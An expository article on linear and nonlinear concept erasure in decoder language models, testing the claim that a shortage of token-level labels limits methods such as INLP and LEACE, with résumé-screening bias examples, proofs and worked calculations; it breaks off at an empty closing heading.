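# Concept erasure in decoder-only language models, and the shortage of token-level labels

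## Concept erasure and the claim that it does not carry over to decoders

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. Concept erasure edits these vectors so that a given class of predictors, usually linear ones, can no longer recover a chosen concept from them, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. Researchers developed the best-known methods mainly on word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, and on encoder models such as BERT. The large language models in use today are mostly decoders, which have a different design, and how far erasure carries over to them is an open question. One explanation for the difficulty is a shortage of labels. A decoder has a vector for every token at every layer, but few data sets have a label for every token.

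### A résumé inside a model

Suppose an employer has a language model screen job applications. The prompt contains a job advertisement, a résumé and an instruction to answer yes or no, where yes means an interview. The résumé belongs to Maria Keller, a senior accountant, and includes the line "She managed a team of six".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Each token starts out as a vector, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, drawing on the vectors of other tokens through an operation called attention. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The original BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), so it produces 4,800 hidden states for a résumé of 400 tokens. Because of attention,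 the hidden state for "accountant" on Maria's résumé can differ from the one on an otherwise identical résumé from a man called Mark.

A concept, in this literature, is a property with labelled values. In most of the data sets, gender has two values, female and male. To find out whether hidden states carry a concept, researchers train a linear probe on them. A probe for gender gives a hidden state *h* the score *w · h + b*, where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. A positive score counts as "female" and a negative one as "male". Researchers fit *w* and *b* to examples, each a hidden state paired with its label. If the fitted probe predicts gender on new résumés better than always guessing the more common gender, then gender is linearly readable from the hidden states. The probe learns whatever the annotators marked as gender, so it is less reliable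 if they labelled the examples badly.

Erasure methods use the same pairs to find an edit to the hidden states that leaves a new probe, trained on the edited states, no better than the constant guess. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) works towards this by removing one probe's direction after another, while LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves it with a single formula.

### Why people erase concepts

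One reason is fairness. An employer who screens applicants with a model does not want the answer Maria gets to depend on whether her name is Maria or Mark. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the Fortune 500 use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and test models for differences in how they treat male and female candidates. They took about 6,000 real job postings, wrote pairs of candidate profiles that matched in education and work history but differed in name, and had each model answer with a single yes or no. Across 48,048 pairs of male and female names, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by between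 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

Because the gap has since reversed, an employer who had corrected for the 2023 gap by raising women's scores would have made things worse with almost every later model. Erasure does not depend on the direction of the gap. If the hidden states carry no trace of gender that the rest of the network can use, the screener cannot favour either gender. An employer could instead delete names and pronouns from the résumé, but other details can still reveal a candidate's demographic group. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that a college affiliation on an anonymised résumé was enough to produce a racial gap.

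Researchers also erase concepts to find out whether a model uses them. A successful probe shows that gender can be read from the hidden states, but the model's yes or no may not depend on it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning behind the stronger test in *LEACE*. A model cannot use a concept if its hidden states hold no information about it, so one can remove the information, run the model again and see what changes. If the gap between Maria and Mark closes, gender was influencing the answers. But an edit that also removes some of the information about Maria's accounting experience will change answers too, and attributing that change to gender would overestimate gender's influence. Such unintended losses are usually called collateral damage.

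Erasure is one of several ways to measure a concept's influence, and not obviously the best. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes résumé screening, with gender among its concepts. They specified a causal model of how a candidate's attributes depend on one another and had a language model write a résumé from those attributes. They then changed one attribute, updated those that depend on it, and had the language model write the résumé again from the updated attributes. The reference effect is the change in the screener's prediction between the two versions. They scored several kinds of explanation method against this effect, including linear erasure. Methods that match a text with other, similar generated texts did best overall, but still had considerable room for improvement.

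### Another practice with the same name

"Concept erasure" also refers to work with a different target. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes PISCES, a method meant to erase subjects such as Harry Potter or guns, so that the model can no longer give correct information about them. PISCES edits the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer computes. The weights stay the same for every text, whereas hidden states are computed anew for each one.

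PISCES edits the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately and, according to earlier evidence, hold much of a model's factual knowledge. An auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder breaks each weight vector in these layers into many features that are easier to interpret. The researchers pick out the features that promote words connected with the subject, find the weight vectors in which those features are strong, set the features to negative values, and put the rebuilt vectors back into the model. On Gemma-2-2b-it, a small decoder, the edited model kept about 14% of its original accuracy on questions about the erased subjects and about 84% on questions about similar subjects.

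Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, extend the approach with EMBER, which edits the model's input embeddings. They define concept erasure as a lasting change to the weights, explicitly distinguishing it from edits made while the model runs. They therefore measure success differently, by training the edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept and testing how much knowledge of it returns. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy after this retraining reached 35% under their full method, compared with 70 to 76% under earlier methods.

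Erasing gender from a screener's hidden states is not meant to remove the model's knowledge of gender. Without the edit, the same model could still explain what gender is and guess it from a first name. The data requirements also differ. For each subject, Suslik and colleagues collected 300 Wikipedia sentences about it and another 300 from Wikipedia at large, then automatically labelled each token by whether it occurred in one set, the other or both. A shortage of token-level labels therefore hardly affects this work. From here on, concept erasure means editing hidden states to remove an attribute.

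### Encoders and decoders

Encoders and decoders are both stacks of layers with attention, but they differ in which tokens can attend to which. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes an encoder that uses the context to the left and right of every token in all layers. During training, a procedure selects 15% of the tokens and hides most of them, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on either side. People use encoders to classify and tag text, but seldom to write it.

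A decoder processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. It is trained to predict the next token, and it generates text the same way, by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting another. The yes or no from Maria's screener is likewise the token it predicts after the prompt.

The restriction limits where a decoder can represent a concept. Suppose a résumé begins "Application for senior accountant, Maria Keller". In a decoder, the hidden states for the first four words are the same at every layer whether the first name is Maria or Mark, because later words cannot affect them. These states therefore cannot carry the applicant's gender, whereas in an encoder they can, because the name can affect them.

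BERT places a special marker, written [CLS], in front of every text. A classifier that judges the text as a whole usually takes as its input the marker's hidden state at the last layer, a summary vector that stands for the whole text. If an employer used BERT with such a classifier to sort résumés, erasing gender would mean editing one vector per résumé. The examples for fitting the edit would be easy to get, since they require only a record of each applicant's gender.

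### The claim and its four premises

In June 2025, Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Marks, of Anthropic, claimed that earlier erasure methods are of limited direct use in modern decoders because "dense, token-level labels for a concept are often not available". They wrote that these methods were mainly meant for word embeddings and encoder-only models, and relied on densely labelled data to operate on a single summary vector. They did not test the claim, which they made in a survey of earlier work on editing model internals, leading up to their own method for editing a decoder's hidden states while the model runs.

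The wording confuses dense labelling with having a label for every vector. A method that edits one vector per text needs one sequence-level label per text, which is close to the opposite of dense labelling. The claim makes better sense if it means that every vector in the fitting data should have its own label. A biography with one [CLS] vector and one recorded gender meets that condition, but a résumé with 400 hidden states at each layer meets it only if somebody supplies 400 token-level labels.

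Read this way, the claim rests on four premises.

1. Researchers built the erasure methods around a summary vector.
2. A decoder has no summary vector that would suffice, so one has to edit the hidden states of all its tokens.
3. Editing every token requires token-level labels.
4. For most concepts such labels are missing.

The following sections test these arguments, which are not equally strong. Erasure methods were first developed around summary vectors, but a method can work well outside the setting in which it arose. The history is also mixed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the [CLS] vectors of short biographies, but in the same paper they applied LEACE to every token in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of decoders, with part of speech as the concept. Karvonen and Marks cite this paper for the shortage of labels. Neither of its two text collections came with part-of-speech tags,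 so the researchers used a tagging program to label millions of tokens.

Whether a decoder lacks a summary vector depends partly on what the vector is for. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), which compares language models with brain scans, used the [CLS] vector where a model had one and averaged the token vectors where it did not. An average is good enough for that comparison, but Maria's screener never computes with the average of its hidden states, so editing that average would not change its yes-or-no answer. The hidden state of the last token is a better candidate because the answer comes from it. But if one edits it at only a single middle layer, attention at the next layer can bring gender back in from the unedited hidden states of "Maria" and "She".

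Labels can be "missing", as the last premise puts it, for two reasons. Sometimes a token has a correct label that nobody has recorded, and money or a tagging program will help. In other cases it is hard to say what the correct label would be. "She" on Maria's résumé is plainly female, but annotators asked for the gender of "team" or "six" would have no good answer, even though the hidden states of both words may well encode Maria's gender.

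The premise most open to dispute is that editing every token requires token-level labels. Labels are needed only to fit the edit. Once fitted, an edit such as LEACE is a fixed function from vectors to vectors, so one can apply it to every token of a new résumé without labels. Even the fitting may not need labels that are true of each individual token. One could label all 400 tokens of Maria's résumé "female" and all of Mark's "male" (a broadcast label), then fit the edit on the token vectors and their labels. Karvonen and Marks edit every token of a decoder using only labels for whole texts. If such labels are good enough, the shortage of token-level labels matters much less than their remark suggests, even if the shortage is real. Whether they are good enough depends on what the erasure formulas take as input and which predictors their guarantee covers.

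## What linear erasure guarantees and what it needs

### Linear guardedness

After a successful erasure, a new probe for gender should do no better than a constant guess. There are two ways to make this precise. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, uses accuracy. It defines vectors as linearly guarded for gender if no linear classifier predicts gender from them more accurately than always guessing the more common gender.

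Belrose and colleagues instead use the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. The loss is small if a classifier gives Maria a 90% probability of being female, and large if it gives her 10%. In this second sense, vectors are linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This has to hold for every convex loss, which means a loss where the average of several predictions never has a higher loss than the predictions have on average. Cross-entropy, which people usually minimise when they train a classifier, is convex.

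The two definitions are not equivalent. Suppose each vector is a single number, and three women have the numbers −1, −1 and 2 while three men have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0. The rule "negative means female" gets four of the six right, whereas a constant guess gets three, so the numbers are not guarded in the first sense, but they are guarded in the second, as the next few paragraphs show. The number of errors is not a convex loss, so LEACE's guarantee does not cover it. But a probe trained in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy, would still learn nothing from these six numbers. From here on, "linear guardedness" has the second meaning.

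### Why equal means are enough

The central result in *LEACE* is that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same mean vector. For two classes, the proof is short in both directions.

If the women's vectors and the men's vectors have the same mean *μ*, then any linear predictor *w · x + b* has the same mean prediction, *w · μ + b*, for both groups, because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. Since the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss of its mean prediction. Predicting the constant *w · μ + b* for everyone therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor, so the concept is linearly guarded.

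To prove the converse, assume that no linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy than the best constant. Let *z* be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let *p* be the share of women. The best constant assigns everyone probability *p* of being female. Since no change to the weights can lower the loss from there, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that point. For cross-entropy this derivative is the average of *(p − z)x*, so the average of *zx* equals *p* times the average of *x*. Because *z* is 0 for men, the average of *zx* is also *p* times the women's mean. Dividing by *p*, the women's mean equals the overall mean, so the men's mean must equal it too.

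This argument also shows that linear guardedness and equal class means are each equivalent to zero covariance between the vectors and the labels, because that covariance is the average of *zx* minus *p* times the average of *x*.

Let *δ* denote the women's mean vector minus the men's. A linear probe with weights *w* scores women higher than men by *w · δ* on average, and this difference is the only linear information to remove. An edit that multiplies each vector by a matrix *P* and adds a constant achieves linear guardedness if and only if *Pδ* = 0. With more than two classes, *P* must send every difference between class means to zero.

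However, the condition concerns only averages. If an employer computes a linear score from the edited vectors, women and men will have the same average. But if the employer interviews everyone above a cutoff, it could still invite more men than women, for instance if the men's scores are more spread out and the cutoff is high.

### Removing one direction or a hundred

INLP predates this theorem by three years. It first fits a linear classifier for gender, with weights *w*, to the labelled vectors. It then removes the component of each vector along *w*, replacing *x* with *x − w(w · x)/(w · w)*, so the classifier gives every vector the same score. A second classifier, trained on the edited vectors, may still predict gender from another direction, so INLP removes that direction too and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the majority class. For a concept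 with two values, each round removes one dimension. The rounds combine into a single projection matrix.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds on GloVe word embeddings and 300 on BERT's [CLS] vectors, and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But INLP can remove far more than it has to, as a small example shows. Each vector in the example has two numbers, with overall mean *μ* = 0, covariance matrix Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and *δ* = (1, 0). On average, the vectors for women are 1 higher than those for men in the first number and no different in the second, although the two numbers are correlated.

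A classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹*δ*, which here is (2, −1) up to scale. The second number gets a negative weight because it helps cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to gender. After INLP removes the direction (2, −1), all vectors lie on the line through (1, 2), and the two means still differ along that line. INLP then needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension and leaves every vector at (0, 0), even though setting the first number to zero would have been enough.

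*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that INLP generally removes more directions than necessary in linear regression, for the reason seen in this example. The paper's alternative, R-LACE, trains a classifier to minimize its loss against a projection that removes a fixed number of directions and is chosen to maximize that loss. Searching over projections is awkward because an average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE allows all such averages and alternates small improvements to the two sides.

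R-LACE and INLP were both tested on [CLS] vectors of short biographies. Before the edit, a linear classifier predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% one would get by always guessing the more common gender. One round of INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%. After 100 rounds it had fallen to 53.2%, but another classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions had also dropped, from 79.1% to 71.9%. With R-LACE, profession accuracy was still 78.9%.

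The theorem explains how this is consistent with the earlier finding that gender occupies many directions. A classifier can read gender along any direction *w* for which *w · δ* is not zero, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has many such directions at right angles to one another. They all depend on *δ*, so removing *δ* stops the classifier from reading gender along any of them.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes Mean Projection, which computes the difference in means and removes each vector's component along it. On word embeddings, one projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

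### LEACE

Mean Projection makes the means equal, so it achieves linear guardedness. LEACE does so too, but with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. For two classes its formula is

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The fraction is a single number *s(x)* for each vector *x*, and the edit subtracts *s(x)* times *δ*. Adding *δ* to a vector raises *s(x)* by exactly 1, so on average the edit subtracts one more *δ* from women's vectors than from men's, which closes the gap between the means. Mean Projection also subtracts a multiple of *δ* that rises by 1 when *δ* is added, but it doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in the vectors. Among all linear choices of *s* that rise by 1 when *δ* is added, LEACE uses the one that varies least over the data, and therefore moves the vectors least.

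In the example, Σ⁻¹ is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. The numerator of *s(x)* is (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and the denominator is 2/3, so *s(x)* = x₁ − x₂/2. Subtracting this from the first number gives

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/2, x₂)

The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The orthogonal projection maps the same vector to (0, x₂), which gives a mean squared change of 2. The two rounds of INLP map it to (0, 0), which gives 4.

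Suppose the first number reflects both gender and seniority and the second reflects seniority alone. If Maria's vector is (1.5, 1), the orthogonal projection turns it into (0, 1) and LEACE turns it into (0.5, 1). The 0.5 that LEACE keeps is the best linear estimate of the first number from the second. The second number has the same mean for women and men, so this estimate does too, and keeping it does not reveal gender on average.

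Most earlier work had assumed that the edit should be an orthogonal projection, since that moves a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. Belrose and colleagues noticed that guardedness determines only what the edit must send to zero, not which subspace the vectors end up in, and that a better choice of subspace makes the edit smaller.

They also derived a version for cases where the label of every vector to be edited is known. It moves each group's mean to the overall mean. In the example, with as many women as men, it would subtract (0.5, 0) from each woman's vector and add the same to each man's, for a mean squared change of only 0.25. Unlike ordinary LEACE, this version needs labels every time it is used, which in a decoder would mean labelling the tokens as the model runs.

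### What the fit takes as input

LEACE computes only *μ*, Σ and the class means from the pairs of one vector and one label. It can add up these statistics batch by batch, so it doesn't need to store all the vectors. INLP and R-LACE have to train classifiers, but they use the same kind of pairs.

The formula and the proof don't depend on where the vectors came from, so they apply to [CLS] vectors, hidden states of single tokens in a decoder, or data unrelated to language. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also ran R-LACE on photographs of faces, treating the 2,500 pixels of each photograph as one vector. Removing a single direction was enough to hide from a linear classifier whether the person was smiling or wearing glasses. The first premise of the claim about decoders, that researchers built these methods around a summary vector, describes how the methods were tested, but the mathematics doesn't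 require such a vector.

The guarantee depends on having enough pairs to estimate the means well, drawn from the distribution where the edit will be used. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues list this among INLP's limitations and admit that it is hard to achieve in practice. If an employer fits the edit on web biographies and then applies it to résumés, the difference in means may not be the same, and the edit would then leave part of the difference in the résumés.

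Even with the right distribution, the guarantee covers the distribution as a whole and may fail for parts of it. The INLP paper gives an example in which a classifier can't recover gender from a set of biographies as a whole but can still recover it from the nurses' biographies alone. Similarly, if an edit is fitted on all the tokens of many résumés together, the mean hidden states for women and men will be equal over that mixture, but the hidden states of "She", or those of the last token, may still differ between the two groups.

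### The standard test

The usual test of these methods meets almost all of these conditions. It uses Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga et al., 2019), a collection of short web biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's last-layer [CLS] vectors, then predicted the profession with logistic regression, a linear classifier.

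Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The measure of bias was the true-positive-rate gap, which for nurses is the share of female nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses minus the share of male nurses whom it recognises. The root mean square of the gaps across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The classifier also became less prone to favour whichever gender was more common in a profession, as the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

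However, when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because LEACE had made the means equal over all biographies, while the gap compares women and men within a profession, where the means can still differ. A refitted classifier can use these differences if they help it distinguish professions. With INLP, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each round's classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession. Even after they refitted the profession classifier, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 75.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for LEACE because the baselines differ.

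The test is also about as easy as possible for a linear method. Each text has one vector and one correct label, the training and test biographies come from the same collection, and a linear classifier works directly on the edited vector. In a decoder, an edit at a middle layer is followed by many nonlinear layers.

### Nonlinear erasure

Nonlinear predictors can often recover what a linear edit has hidden. After INLP on the GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. After R-LACE on the same embeddings, two kinds of nonlinear classifier exceeded 90%. The upper layers of a language model might also be able to recover an erased concept from an edited hidden state.

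Ruling this out would require the edited vectors to be independent of gender, with the same distribution for women and men and not just the same mean. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can achieve this without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form.

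Several methods nonetheless aim for independence. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes LEOPARD, which learns a projection that brings the groups' distributions closer together. Its training objective does not explicitly force the groups' means to match, so LEOPARD first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE to ensure linear erasure.

Obliviator, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, trains a network to reduce HSIC, a measure that extends covariance to nonlinear relationships. With a suitable choice of functions to compare, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the labels are independent. If it were exactly zero for the whole population, no predictor could recover the concept, but training can only make an estimate of it small on a finite sample. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes Obliviator as the best previous method and counts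 it among those with limited guarantees of complete erasure.

Their own method, from October 2026, is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses a vector into a code and the second reconstructs the vector from that code. The second network also receives the concept's label, such as the person's gender, so the code does not have to contain that information. The training objective again uses HSIC to penalise any dependence between the code and the label, while the reconstruction error penalises the loss of other information.

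Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code keeps as much information about the original vector as any code independent of the concept can. They assume that each vector's concept value and its other content are independent, together determine the vector, and can both be recovered from it. This result belongs to the entropy-based part of the proof, which covers only discrete variables.

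This theorem assumes independence from the concept and proves only that nothing else is lost. LEACE's formula makes the class means equal on the data used to fit it, but training an autoencoder is not guaranteed to achieve independence. The theorem's assumption about the other content is also doubtful for biographies. Some professions have many more women than others, so a vector cannot keep everything about profession and reveal nothing about gender. Simai and colleagues simulated a concept that depended on part of the other content. Their method still erased the concept, but it lost more of that part as the dependence grew.

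On BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender fell to about 56% after erasure, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy was still about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% in a version that also learned from the profession labels. A stricter test used two collections of tweets, with race inferred from dialect as the concept. It never detected any dependence between code and concept in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 it detected some in 13 of 20 from one collection and 10 of 20 from the other.

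These methods take the same input as LEACE, pairs of a vector and a label, and the experiments still use one vector per text. For BERT this is the [CLS] vector. For the decoders (GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA), Simai and colleagues averaged the token vectors, as Obliviator's developers had done. Their method's encoded vector also could not be put directly back into a model, because it has 512 numbers and the next layer expects a full hidden state. A hidden state would first have to be reconstructed from it, using the same value of the concept for every text. Simai and colleagues do edit hidden states this way during generation, but to steer the output towards a chosen value, such as non-toxic language.

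## The summary vector and what a decoder has in its place

In the standard test on Bias in Bios, the profession classifier's only input is BERT's last-layer [CLS] vector. LEACE therefore needs to edit only that vector, because the classifier has no other source of information about gender.

This depends more on where the edit takes place than on BERT being an encoder. If an employer edited the [CLS] vector at a middle layer, attention at the next layer could copy gender information back into it from the other tokens. This cannot happen to the final [CLS] vector because no layer comes after it.

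### One step of generation

Suppose the prompt for Maria's screener ends with "Answer:". The colon is the last token, so the model predicts yes or no from the colon's hidden state. At each layer, several attention heads update that state. A head computes a query, which is a list of numbers, from the colon's hidden state, and it has a key and a value for every token up to and including the colon, computed from those tokens' hidden states. It gives token *i* the weight

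aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where *q* is the query, *kᵢ* is the key of token *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the layer adds the result, multiplied by a further matrix, to the colon's hidden state.

Later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, so software computes them once and stores them. In a model with 32 layers, a prompt of 400 tokens leaves 12,800 stored sets of keys and values, any of which may carry Maria's gender. If the employer removes gender from the colon's hidden state at layer 10, an attention head at layer 11 can give a high weight to "She" and add its value to the colon's state, making gender readable there again. Editing the earlier tokens as well would help only if it happened during prompt processing, before the software stored their keys and values.

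The last layer is an exception because no attention follows it. The model multiplies the colon's final hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a one-word answer, the colon's final hidden state is therefore a summary vector in the same sense as BERT's. An employer could collect it from a few thousand résumés, pair each with the applicant's recorded gender and fit LEACE. Most decoders rescale the vector just before the output matrix, which is not a linear operation, so the edit should come after that. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" would then have the same average for women and men. The second premise of the claim about decoders, that they have no summary vector that would suffice, is false in this case.

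It becomes more plausible when the answer is longer than a word. If the model answers "No" and goes on to explain why, "No" becomes a new token with its own hidden states, which draw on the stored keys and values of "Maria" and "She" at every layer. Editing the colon's final state does not change those keys and values. The employer could also edit the final state of each new token, but would need to fit that edit on states from such positions, and every layer below would still have access to gender.

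### Where a decoder keeps a concept

If a decoder gathered a concept at a few predictable tokens, one could edit only those tokens. The best-known evidence that decoders do this comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters represent sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), and found that one direction in the hidden states captured most of it. One of their prompts was similar to "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 small, some attention heads at the last token attended directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed". Other heads copied sentiment to the second "movie", and the last token drew on that as well.

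A harder task used short stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. Tigges and colleagues ran Pythia-2.8b on one story while replacing the attention values at chosen tokens with those from a version that reversed the preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Replacing the values for the whole phrase about each person, including its comma, reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 75%. Replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing the rest of the phrases (38%).

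In a variant with full stops after the phrases, the stops mattered more as the distance grew. Replacing the values at the stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those in the phrases when there was no extra text before the question, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

They also tested natural text, using one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would get 50%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. The researchers compare the commas to BERT's classification token, [CLS]. But BERT's classifier depends on [CLS] alone, whereas the commas were only a partial summary and Pythia could still use the original words.

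This finding is three years old and comes from small models. Later work on sentiment has mostly looked at directions, not at which tokens hold them. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that linear classifiers can read sentiment across the layers of LLaMA models of several sizes, and examines whether a single direction is enough. Its dataset pairs texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment, and also varies how the sentiment is used. If the difference between positive and negative sentiment depends on usage, an edit fitted on all usages together could leave sentiment readable within each of them.

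Newer evidence on positions comes from research on monitoring. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) hid personal data in documents of up to 2,048 tokens and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to detect whether a document contained any. A small neural network that received one vector for the whole document was right on 72% of 100 test documents. Two other probes were right on all 100. One scored every token separately and kept the highest scores. The other added one learned vector at the end of the document and let it attend to stored keys and values, in a small extra layer that Qwen3.5 uses to predict several tokens ahead.

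In this comparison, the probe that scored each token used a middle layer and the network used the last one, so position may not explain the whole difference. The paper also calls the network a last-token probe in some places but describes its input as an average over tokens in others. The input is clearer in a second task, where the probes had to detect whether a user's request contradicted the system prompt and the network received the last token's final hidden state. The network reached 80.2% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 92.9% for the probe that scored every token and 90.1% for the one with the added vector. So a current decoder does not always collect the information it has processed into the last token. It has little need to, since attention can retrieve that information from earlier tokens when a later prediction requires it.

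### Guarding each position separately

The safer course is to edit all the positions. Suppose an employer fits a separate LEACE edit for each position, so that every position's hidden states have zero covariance with the applicant's gender. Any fixed linear combination of the positions is then guarded too, because covariance is linear. If *hᵢ* is the hidden state at position *i*, *Aᵢ* any fixed matrix and *z* the label, then

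Cov(Σᵢ Aᵢhᵢ, z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ Cov(hᵢ, z) = 0

A plain average over positions is one such combination. Attention is not, because its weights depend on the hidden states themselves.

Suppose two positions each hold an independent random number, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Multiplying the two numbers always recovers the label, but even a nonlinear probe on a single position can do no better than guessing, because one number alone gives no information about the label. A linear probe on both numbers can't do better either, because neither number is correlated with the label.

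One attention head can do the multiplication. Let the numbers be *x₁* and *x₂*, and let each hidden state also contain a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. Let the query at the second position be *x₂*, the keys *x₁* and *x₂*, and the values the two markers. The exponents in the softmax are *x₁x₂*, which is the label, and *x₂²*, which is always 1. The head outputs the attention weight on the first position, which is e/(e + e) = 0.5 when the label is +1 and e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 0.12 when it is −1. After one layer, a linear probe on the second position can read the label perfectly, although both positions were guarded before.

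An employer could fit another edit after this layer to remove the new difference in means, but would have to do the same at every layer where heads or MLPs combine what earlier edits left behind.

Negation has the same structure as this example. "Fail" is a negative word, but "You never fail" is praise. If half of the sentences in a collection negate their main word, equally often for positive and negative words, neither the word nor the negation alone predicts the sentiment of the sentence. An edit fitted to sentence-level sentiment labels would leave both in place. Decoders combine the two. In 27 examples with negation, Tigges and colleagues measured the position of the negated word's hidden state along their sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. The position changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they had fitted the direction.

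The example proves only that guarding each position separately is not enough to guard the whole text. It doesn't show how often a trained model would reconstruct an applicant's gender from guarded positions. "Maria" and "She" each reveal gender on their own, and a separate edit at each position can handle that.

### A softmax over the whole vocabulary

LEACE's guarantee also has a gap at the output, even with a single vector. The guarantee covers linear predictors, but a later classifier may see only the model's choice, which depends on the edited vector but is not a linear function of it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) studies this case for log-linear models, which compute one linear score per class and apply a softmax. With two classes, and under certain assumptions, such a model cannot pass the erased concept on to a later classifier,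 but with more classes one can construct a model that does.

For example, suppose each edited vector is one number *x*, which is 0 for all men and either 1 or −1, equally often, for women. Both groups have mean 0, so gender is linearly guarded. Now suppose a model chooses the word with the highest logit from three words whose logits are 2*x*, −2*x* and 1. For women, it chooses the first or second word, depending on the sign of *x*. For men, the logits are 0, 0 and 1, so it chooses the third. The chosen word therefore reveals the person's gender.

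With two words, the choice depends on whether *x* is above or below a single cutoff. That cutoff can separate half of the women from everyone else, but it can't separate all the women from all the men. So a choice between two words can still leak some information when the means are equal, which is why the result for two classes needs its assumptions. A third word adds a second cutoff, and two cutoffs are enough here to separate the groups completely.

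A decoder chooses among far more than three words (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). A screener that may only answer yes or no is close to the two-word case, but one that explains its decision can reveal gender through any of its word choices, even if every final hidden state is guarded. The later classifier can be the model itself, which receives each token it has generated as input for the next step, or a person reading the explanation, who may notice a pattern in the wording. The product example applies to the output too, since two words that are each equally common for women and men can still reveal gender in combination.

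This result shows only that leakage is possible. Nobody trains a decoder to encode gender in its choice among three words, and a real output matrix may leak little or nothing, but linear guardedness cannot rule out leakage.

### Pooling a decoder's states

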